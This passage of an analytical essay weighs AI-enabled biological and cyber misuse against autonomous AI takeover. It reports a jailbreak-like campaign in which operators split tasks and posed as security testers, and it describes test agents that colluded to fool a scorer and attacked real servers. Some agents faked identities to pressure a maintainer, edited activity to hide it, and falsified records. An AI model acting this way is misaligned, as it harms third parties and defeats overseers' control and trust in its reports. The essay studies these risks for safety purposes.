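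The fourth capability partly depends on the user. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or decide what to ask next. A model can partly compensate by asking questions, explaining what a failed result looks like and handling vague requests. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding about badly written questions suggests that models are getting better at this. But a model that scores 60 percent alone may be little help to someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

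These four could still be one underlying ability at different levels of difficulty. They seem to improve together, since the 2026 models made fewer mistakes and coped better with poor questions. But at any given time models are much better at some than at others, and people differ in which ones they need. The man in the rented room needs all four, while a trained specialist can spot errors and judge answers herself, so she may need only recall and some adaptation outside her own field. Chan and colleagues likewise expect people with basic university training to gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can evaluate the answers.

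This weakens the claim that misuse needs only one capability, at least for novices, although four is still fewer than a takeover requires. A takeover also requires the ability to check one's own work and recover from mistakes. AI may therefore supply the knowledge that a specialist lacks well before takeover is possible, but an AI reliable enough to guide a complete beginner might be closer to having the persistence and judgment that takeover needs.

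## What stands between having the knowledge and carrying out an attack?

Even with perfect advice, a lone attacker would have to buy the materials, do the laboratory work and keep at it for months. If most people who want to kill on a large scale can't or won't do this, better advice adds less danger than it seems to.

### A cult with money and scientists

Several biosecurity specialists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence*, an Irish Times article on how AI companies are preparing for biological misuse, brought up the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour. The article reports 13 dead and thousands injured, while Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* reports 14 dead and hundreds injured.

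In the early 1990s, Aum also tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, and as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody.

Few attackers will be as well equipped as this cult, which had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees, and kept trying for years. With the same money and the same need for secrecy, it killed people with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Its trouble with biology therefore probably came from a lack of knowledge or skill in that field.

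A modern AI system might have made the cult much more dangerous if its scientists made mistakes that a competent adviser would have caught. Advice would have helped them less if they understood the science but couldn't carry it out reliably.

### How hard is the practical work?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, thinks analysts exaggerate what written knowledge can do. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technology after another would make these weapons easy to build. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that programs struggled because they lacked *hands-on skill*, and that access to technology was never the main obstacle. Hands-on skill, also called tacit knowledge, is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

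Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and it took five years to achieve production. The staff had to adapt the instructions to their own equipment, expertise and local conditions, which required three additional years of testing, and their weapon differed from the original. The factory meant to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed the designers on site.

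Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds this kind of know-how in individuals, in teams, and in an organization's habits and the way it divides up its work. Individuals may not notice what they are doing that makes an experiment work. Teams have some know-how that no member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secret programs are especially bad at building this know-how, because the precautions that keep them hidden also get in the way of learning. She says Aum, Iraq and the Soviet Union all show that the mere prospect of an inspection or a police visit can make a program stop work, move its equipment or destroy part of its stock.

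She also objects that most assessments stop too early. Turning a dangerous organism into a weapon takes further stages, each of which requires different expertise and brings new chances of ruining the product. Despite their resources, the American and Soviet programs sometimes ran into contamination they couldn't overcome.

She argues that AI advice has two weaknesses. People without basic skills can't tell whether the advice is correct, as the Active Site trial suggested, and even flawless instructions don't give them the skill to carry out the work. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* similarly argues that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory that people get from hands-on mentors.

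The SecureBio scientists Jia and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in October 2026. They think that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
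| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are barriers for a novice, who would usually need a mentor to learn them. But they claim that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that some 7,500 students enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

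Both sides agree that expert judgment takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. Outsiders can't easily check the claim that he doesn't, because a convincing public demonstration would amount to a recipe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from states making weapons to military standards, while a terrorist might settle for something much cruder and less reliable. Her cases are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build an arsenal than of how hard it is to carry out a single attack.

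The degree figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because those students had teachers, working equipment and classmates to copy, and the man in the rented room has none of these. Few beginners in the Active Site trial finished all the core tasks, even with a proper laboratory. But the number of people trying also matters. A barrier that stops 95 beginners out of 100 is good protection against one attacker, but if a hundred try independently, the chance that it stops them all is about 0.6 percent (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006).

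### Buying synthetic DNA

An attacker also needs materials, which governments can control no matter what he knows or can learn from an AI system. The most debated controls concern synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for laboratories. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that viruses can be rebuilt from it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. In 2016, Canadian researchers used DNA ordered from a company to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had disappeared from nature decades earlier.

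A company that screens its orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer if it finds a match. Until late 2026, American companies did this voluntarily. Many follow a common protocol developed by their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes this arrangement as useful but "largely an honor system". He argues that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

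In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. On November 5, the White House issued a national policy instead, 15 months after the executive order's deadline.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains the new federal rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must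 block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The biggest change is that the federal government will check suppliers' screening, whereas the 2024 framework that this policy replaces relied mainly on suppliers' own word that they were screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems against them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. The requirements will be phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

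These rules don't apply to the man in the rented room because he has no federal grant. He may buy from any company that will sell to him. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen them all, but it isn't required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

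Other gaps would remain even then. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, gives the views of three American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but thinks the minimum order length leaves a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, not the many older ones already in laboratories, and that people can obtain or alter dangerous organisms without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

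Screening also works less well on sequences nobody has seen before. Gammack warns that databases of known threats become less reliable as AI gets better at designing DNA unlike anything in nature. NTI therefore wants the law to authorize tests of screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

A buyer whom American DNA synthesis companies turned away could try suppliers abroad. China has about 34 percent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could still have effects overseas, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

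Customer checks on DNA orders work best against attackers with the fewest resources. Someone with no laboratory or institution looks suspicious, while a specialist who orders through her employer looks like any other customer. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, was a biodefense researcher at an army laboratory. He already had the material, so no check on DNA orders would have caught him.

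### Motive and ability

Amodei also discusses Ivins, as one of the exceptions to the argument that people able to release a plague rarely want to kill huge numbers of strangers. Such people would probably have a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Many of those who do want to kill on that scale are disturbed loners without the training or the patience. Amodei concludes that people with the ability may be less likely to have the motive, and society has been relying on this without planning to.

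He worries that AI will break the connection. To do so, it only has to let people who already want mass death skip the training that used to filter most of them out.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Amodei's examples are mostly of people who had both, such as Ivins, Aum's scientists and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent mail bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei says they became famous because they were so unusual. That may be true, but a few famous cases can't show how common the motive is among scientists compared with everyone else.

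Biological weapons have caused very few publicly known deaths since the Second World War, according to a New York Times analysis summarized by the Greek news site enikos.gr, but the historical record doesn't show why. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, and how many the plotters gave up because the work was too hard. AI could make a much bigger difference if most would-be attackers gave up because of the difficulty than if hardly anyone tried.

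If basic laboratory skills are as common as Jia and colleagues at SecureBio say, millions of people have had them for decades. A lack of skill then can't explain why so few attacks have happened, and a lack of motive, or of some rarer kind of knowledge, must explain more of it.

Amodei writes that "the best objection" to his view is that people who could use AI for such an attack may not do so. A biological attack might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent individuals. It could also take months of careful work, and most disturbed people don't have the patience for that.

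Amodei replies that this would be "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have put sustained effort into their plans. Loners can be patient too. Anders Breivik, who had no technical training, spent more than two months on a rented farm making the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he worries that, across millions of people and several years, even a rare motive could lead to one successful attack.

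The objection is a better reason to expect few attempts than to expect none. It also weakens part of the argument that misuse will come before autonomous takeover. The man in the rented room was a useful example because he had money, time and patience as well as a grudge. Someone with only a grudge would need an AI system that could keep him motivated or do most of the work for him.

### An invented attack rate

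Some invented numbers help to show how motive and uplift combine. Suppose that 1 billion people use AI and that 1 in 10 million of them wants to cause mass death. That makes 100 people. Suppose that 1 in 10 of these makes an attempt each year, and that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 attacks a year

If successful attacks happened once a century on average, and AI made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, they would happen once a decade. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given decade would rise from about 10 percent to about 63 percent, even if the number of people who want to kill stayed the same.

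Because the factors multiply, a change in any of them matters as much as the same proportional change in another:

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | One a century |
| Tenfold uplift | 10 | 1 in 100 | One a decade |
| Tenfold uplift, and better odds tempt twice as many to try | 20 | 1 in 100 | One every five years |
| Tenfold uplift, but only a tenth as many try | 1 | 1 in 100 | One a century |
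| Tenfold uplift, and controls on materials stop nine attempts in ten | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | One a century |

The fourth row puts numbers on Amodei's best objection. The third row shows the danger that the objection leaves out, since some people may be holding back now because they expect to fail. The last row shows why controls on DNA orders could matter as much as safeguards on AI, though there is no evidence that any existing control stops nine attempts in ten.

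The same numbers illustrate the effect of breaking the link between ability and motive. At 131,500 a year, American universities would produce about 2.6 million biology graduates in 20 years. If 1 in 10 million of them wanted mass death, we would expect about 0.26 such people, and fewer if ability and motive were negatively correlated. Among a billion AI users, we would expect 100. AI would not give all 100 a graduate's ability, but Amodei thinks it pushes in that direction.

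Treating the uplift as tenfold for everyone is a large assumption. Suppose that 99 of the 100 are novices who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the other is a specialist with a 9 percent chance. The average is still about 1 in 1,000, so the expected rate is still about one attack a century. If AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed but does nothing for the specialist, the rate rises to about one attack every 53 years, a little less than double, because most of the danger came from the specialist to begin with. This may partly explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected the risk of an outbreak to rise by much less than the uplift in the laboratory.

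The invented figures may also assume too many attempts. They imply ten serious attempts a year, far more than the public record shows. Perhaps most attempts end early and nobody hears of them, as Inglesby's remark allows. If there is only one attempt a year, tenfold uplift raises the expected rate from one attack every thousand years to one every hundred years.

### What experts think, and what people tried in 2026

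Experts agree more about the direction of the risk than about its size. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat in lower barriers for less skilled groups and states. These are judgments that the risk is growing, and they don't give the probability of an epidemic.

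Specialists disagree widely about how much AI raises biological risk. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that his organization anticipates a moment of public alarm about AI and biology, and that either a major disruption of a commercial system or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident" could come within a year. Endy calls the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited and expects more trouble from models that learn directly from genetic data. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says there is no scientific consensus on the level of risk. One reason is that measuring an AI system's abilities in biology usually requires slow, expensive laboratory experiments, while researchers can measure its hacking ability on a computer.

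In September 2026, Anthropic said that between December and August it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Scientists also do such work to understand pandemics, so intent was hard to establish. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of serious dual-use research associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", not of imminent threats that Claude had made possible.

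The people in these cases seem to have had training and institutional support, so they are closer to the specialist and state columns of the four-attacker table than to the disturbed loner. That fits the view that AI is currently most helpful to people who can judge its answers. But one company's list of the cases it caught is a poor sample. A loner might not appear in it because he asked for less, gave up sooner, or ran a model on his own computer.

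Fighters from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices, according to University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 and reported by The Irish Times. The group has money, manpower and the motive to kill, and its fighters turned to AI for knowledge they lacked, much as one would expect from the substitution argument. They asked for help with a kind of weapon they already used, which also fits Amodei's best objection.

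## What happens in hacking, where the AI can do most of the work?

Hacking requires no physical work, whereas Boko Haram's fighters still have to build whatever a chatbot helps them design. An AI agent can, on its own, study a computer system, write code, run it, see whether it worked and try again. The attack needs just software and computing time, so the attacker may have to provide only the intent, a target and a little money.

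In hacking, the AI may leave the attacker very little to do. An agent that can break into a company for a criminal can also break into one without him. In biology, a chatbot that explains virology can't start an outbreak on its own, and it is unclear whether an attacker could do the rest once he had the knowledge.

### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

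The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defenses. After that, they mainly approved key steps, including the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take.

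Claude did most of the work between those decisions, from mapping networks and finding weak points to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it.

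Those figures help determine how many agents one person can direct. If each break-in takes four hours of the model's time and ten minutes of the operator's, one operator can run 24 at once. If it takes only one hour of the model's time, the operator can run six. Either way, a small team could cover 30 targets.

The model's main weakness was that it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The novices in the biology trials also received wrong answers that looked right, but a hacker discovers the error much sooner, because a false password fails the first time he tries it.

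Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and it doesn't explain how it measured "effort". Even if the AI did a large share of the tactical work, the campaign also depended on people, who supplied the targets, the cover story, the software that coordinated everything and, apparently, other teams that took over the access afterwards. GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, so the case shows how much labor AI can save a capable group. Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups could now do the same was still a prediction.

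### Cheaper attackers

Evidence for that prediction came a year later. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels probably connected to malicious use of Cairn, a system that coordinates AI agents to attempt a break-in once it is given a target and an objective. The busiest user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who started on September 25, 2026. His agents tried more than 1,200 websites and got into those of more than 100 companies, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by HuffPost Greece (2026). NorForge's researcher put the computing cost at about $5,000, or roughly $50 for each company breached, and described the methods as amateurish.

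The known damage was small. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site contained only product support material. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, but a low success rate matters little when each attempt takes so little effort.

The FBI warned in November 2026 about a similar tool, ARTEX, an open-source framework that it said lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that warning along with Google's view that such tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to spot. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity blocked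 an attack by an AI agent, and that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 by banning its accounts, but attackers are finding ways around that defense. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set a trap and captured the instructions for an agent that could take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The agent runs on AI models that it hijacks from other people, so its operators pay nothing and have no account to lose. Symantec's trap didn't execute the attacker's tools, so we know what the operators intended but not how well the agent performs.

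### How far a model gets by itself

Criminal cases don't show how much a model can do without help, since investigators rarely know everything the criminal did. Controlled tests measure this better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack, from scouting to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

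A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Small gains in reliability can make a model much more likely to finish a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and at about 98.4 percent to finish 6 times in 10. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would have about a one-in-four chance of finishing three or fewer times, and about the same chance of finishing six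 or more times.

These networks are easier to attack than real ones because the model starts with network access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Criminals can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, but these are somewhat weaker than the best models. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025. The gap had narrowed by July 2026, although AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether they will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

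### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

No person chose the target when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. It had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to public products because it wanted to know what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93 percent of the tasks agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

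OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. On July 8, one of them left a request for help in a software store that they all used, and others found it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. On July 11, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI emphasizes their search for solutions online, but in both accounts they were cheating on a test. A Hugging Face employee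 who worked on the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents took over several servers and obtained some private data and credentials. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One paused because the attack seemed to be outside its instructions. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

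Most of the activity died down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network and eventually gained administrator access to a group of its machines. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, although another OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board as early as May.

OpenAI says its existing monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. It also found that its normal ChatGPT setup made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym. Both findings come from the company's own tests after the breach. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts but relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's counts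 are therefore approximate, but the two reports agree on the main events.

One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase.

### Other attacks that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of them, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models used basic methods and found no complex flaws.

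The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the system was real. In a fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

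Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the transcripts as it describes them support this well. It also considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That judgment is more generous to the company, since Opus 4.7 didn't stop in any of the four runs. Anthropic suggests newer models may respond better, but it has one case of each kind and admits it can't be confident.

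In ten of 122 runs of one AISI hacking test, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI detected unusual traffic and shut everything down within an hour, and it has found no resulting real-world harm.

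AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. But some agents broke those limits even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI says its evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

The six cases in Anthropic's review work out to about 1 in 23,500 runs, while Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Neither figure is an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Most of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no similar opportunity, and AISI's runs combined internet access, a hard task and disabled safeguards.

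Similar reports have followed. HuffPost Greece mentions an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare database during an internal evaluation. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) describes agents that attacked the website of the research group Epoch AI after researchers gave them an impossible task and told them never to stop.

### Directed and undirected attacks compared

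| | Spying campaign (2025) | Website break-ins (2026) | Hugging Face (2026) | Anthropic's tests (2026) | AISI's tests (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | Operators wanted intelligence | Hacker wanted access to companies' sites | Agents sought to pass a test | Models sought to pass a test | Agents sought to pass a test |
| **Planning** | Operators at key decisions, model in between | Agents, after the hacker's instructions | Agents, which divided the work | Model | Mostly one agent |
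| **Persistence** | Several days, with people resuming the work | Hours of attempts on one company | About five days, across many agents | Four of six runs continued after recognizing a real target | Up to three days |
| **Scale** | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Over 1,200 targets, over 100 breached | About 700 attacking agents | Three organizations breached | 19 unauthorized actions, most serious ones failed |
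| **How it ended** | Anthropic banned the accounts | A researcher found the control panel | Many runs ended before OpenAI noticed | One model stopped; a review found the rest | AISI shut it down within an hour |

The clearest difference is intent. GTG-1002 knew what it wanted and why, whereas the undirected agents were trying to pass a test and treated other people's computers as a way to do it. Planning differed much less. The agents at Hugging Face organized themselves on a larger scale than Claude did for GTG-1002, though they also duplicated work and got in each other's way.

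The undirected agents also persisted without anyone urging them on, which was part of the problem. A criminal can decide that a hard target isn't worth the trouble and choose another. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget has no reason to give up unless its training or instructions provide one. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

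Even in the undirected cases, people gave the agents computers, a hacking assignment, permissive settings and time, without intending the harm that followed. A testing team can therefore fill some of the same gaps for an AI as a malicious user does.

The AIs in these cases also didn't need all the functions of a takeover. They had some access, some ability to plan and some ability to hide. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified records of what an agent had done. But the AIs depended on their developers' computers, and nothing in these cases tested whether they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed each time, but its attack still worked because it found a free alternative.

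Human-directed hacking and unauthorized hacking by AI used the same kind of capability and appeared within about a year of each other. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 spies in September 2025, and the earliest unauthorized break-ins by Claude that it later found date from April 2026, seven months later. The two needed roughly similar skill, since the spies mostly used standard open-source tools and Claude's own breaches relied on weak passwords and other basic mistakes. The Hugging Face attack needed more, because the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. This order is only weak evidence that misuse comes first, because laboratories didn't look closely for undirected attacks until July 2026 and may have missed earlier ones.

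A defense against human misuse may do little against an autonomous AI, and vice versa. Training models to stop when a task is impossible won't deter a criminal who runs a model without that training, and banning accounts won't stop an agent inside the laboratory that built it. Ordinary security, such as strong passwords, timely software updates and careful human review, works against both.

### Could hacking kill as many people as a pathogen?

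Hacking probably couldn't cause mass deaths by itself. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. A pathogen can kill the people it infects and spread from them to others, while malicious code has to disrupt something people depend on, such as a hospital, a water system or a power grid. Code can also spread by itself, but an infected computer doesn't usually kill its owner, and engineers can restore machines from backups.

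Suppose about 1,640 people die on a normal day in a country of 60 million. A cyberattack that raised deaths by 10 percent for two weeks would kill about 2,300 people. A pathogen that infected 30 percent of the same population and killed 1 percent of those infected would kill 180,000. The cyberattack's disruption would have to last three years to kill as many people. A long failure of power and water could raise deaths by far more than 10 percent, so the comparison depends heavily on how quickly people can make repairs.

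Attacks on physical infrastructure may be within AI's reach. "Cooling Tower", the second simulation that Mythos Preview completed, involves industrial control systems, though neither simulation has defenders. The financial damage could be very large. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called recent AI advances a "systemic risk" to the global financial system, PYMNTS reports. A cyberattack could therefore pass the $1 billion threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 without killing anyone.

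Hacking is the field in which AI can do the most without human help, but a single attack is less likely to cause mass death. Hacking matters more for takeover, because it can give an AI access, money, computing power and places to keep copies of itself.

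## When does misuse need many capabilities, and takeover fewer?

Unlike a hacker, someone who wants to rule a country needs many people to keep obeying him, so an AI system that helps him seize power may have to replace soldiers who refuse to shoot, clerks who leak and workers who strike. An AI seeking power for itself might not need every takeover capability if people helped it or had already put it in charge of important things.

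### The people a ruler depends on

Amodei thinks that using AI to seize power probably deserves substantially more worry than attacks by individuals and small groups. Today's autocracies, he argues, can only be as brutal as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and AI could remove that limit. He describes four tools that worry him most. Each would take over the work of different people and leave the ruler dependent on others:

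| Tool | People the AI replaces | What the AI must do well | People the ruler still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Soldiers and riot police | Control and coordinate millions of drones | Builders and repairers, unless robots do that too |
| Surveillance | Informers and wiretappers | Break into devices, understand conversations, infer who is disloyal | Officers to act on the findings |
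| Propaganda | Party organizers and broadcasters | Understand each citizen and influence them over months or years | Whoever runs the services people use |
| Strategic advice | Generals, ministers and diplomats | Predict rivals and plan across many fields | Whoever carries out the plan |

To use all four, a ruler needs AI that can plan, persuade, deceive, hack, run machines and understand power. These skills cover about four of the seven capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list for loss of control. The other three are awareness of its own situation, evading oversight and copying itself, which the AI needs less because the ruler wants it to keep running.

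A ruler who already has loyal staff needs far fewer AI capabilities. If one listener can keep up with 50 people, a government needs 200,000 listeners to follow the conversations of 10 million. If an AI system reads everything and flags one person in a thousand, 200 listeners can follow the 10,000 people flagged. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the general point that state surveillance is older than AI, and that AI dramatically cuts the cost and labor of large-scale surveillance. A government with a loyal police force could make good use of this one capability, but a plotter without police would have nobody to arrest the people it flagged.

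Amodei's ranking of whom to worry about partly follows this logic. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies, which lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, fourth. Amodei has a commercial interest here, since he runs an American AI company and uses the ranking to argue against selling chips to China. Still, he seems broadly right that AI most quickly increases the power of those who already control state institutions.

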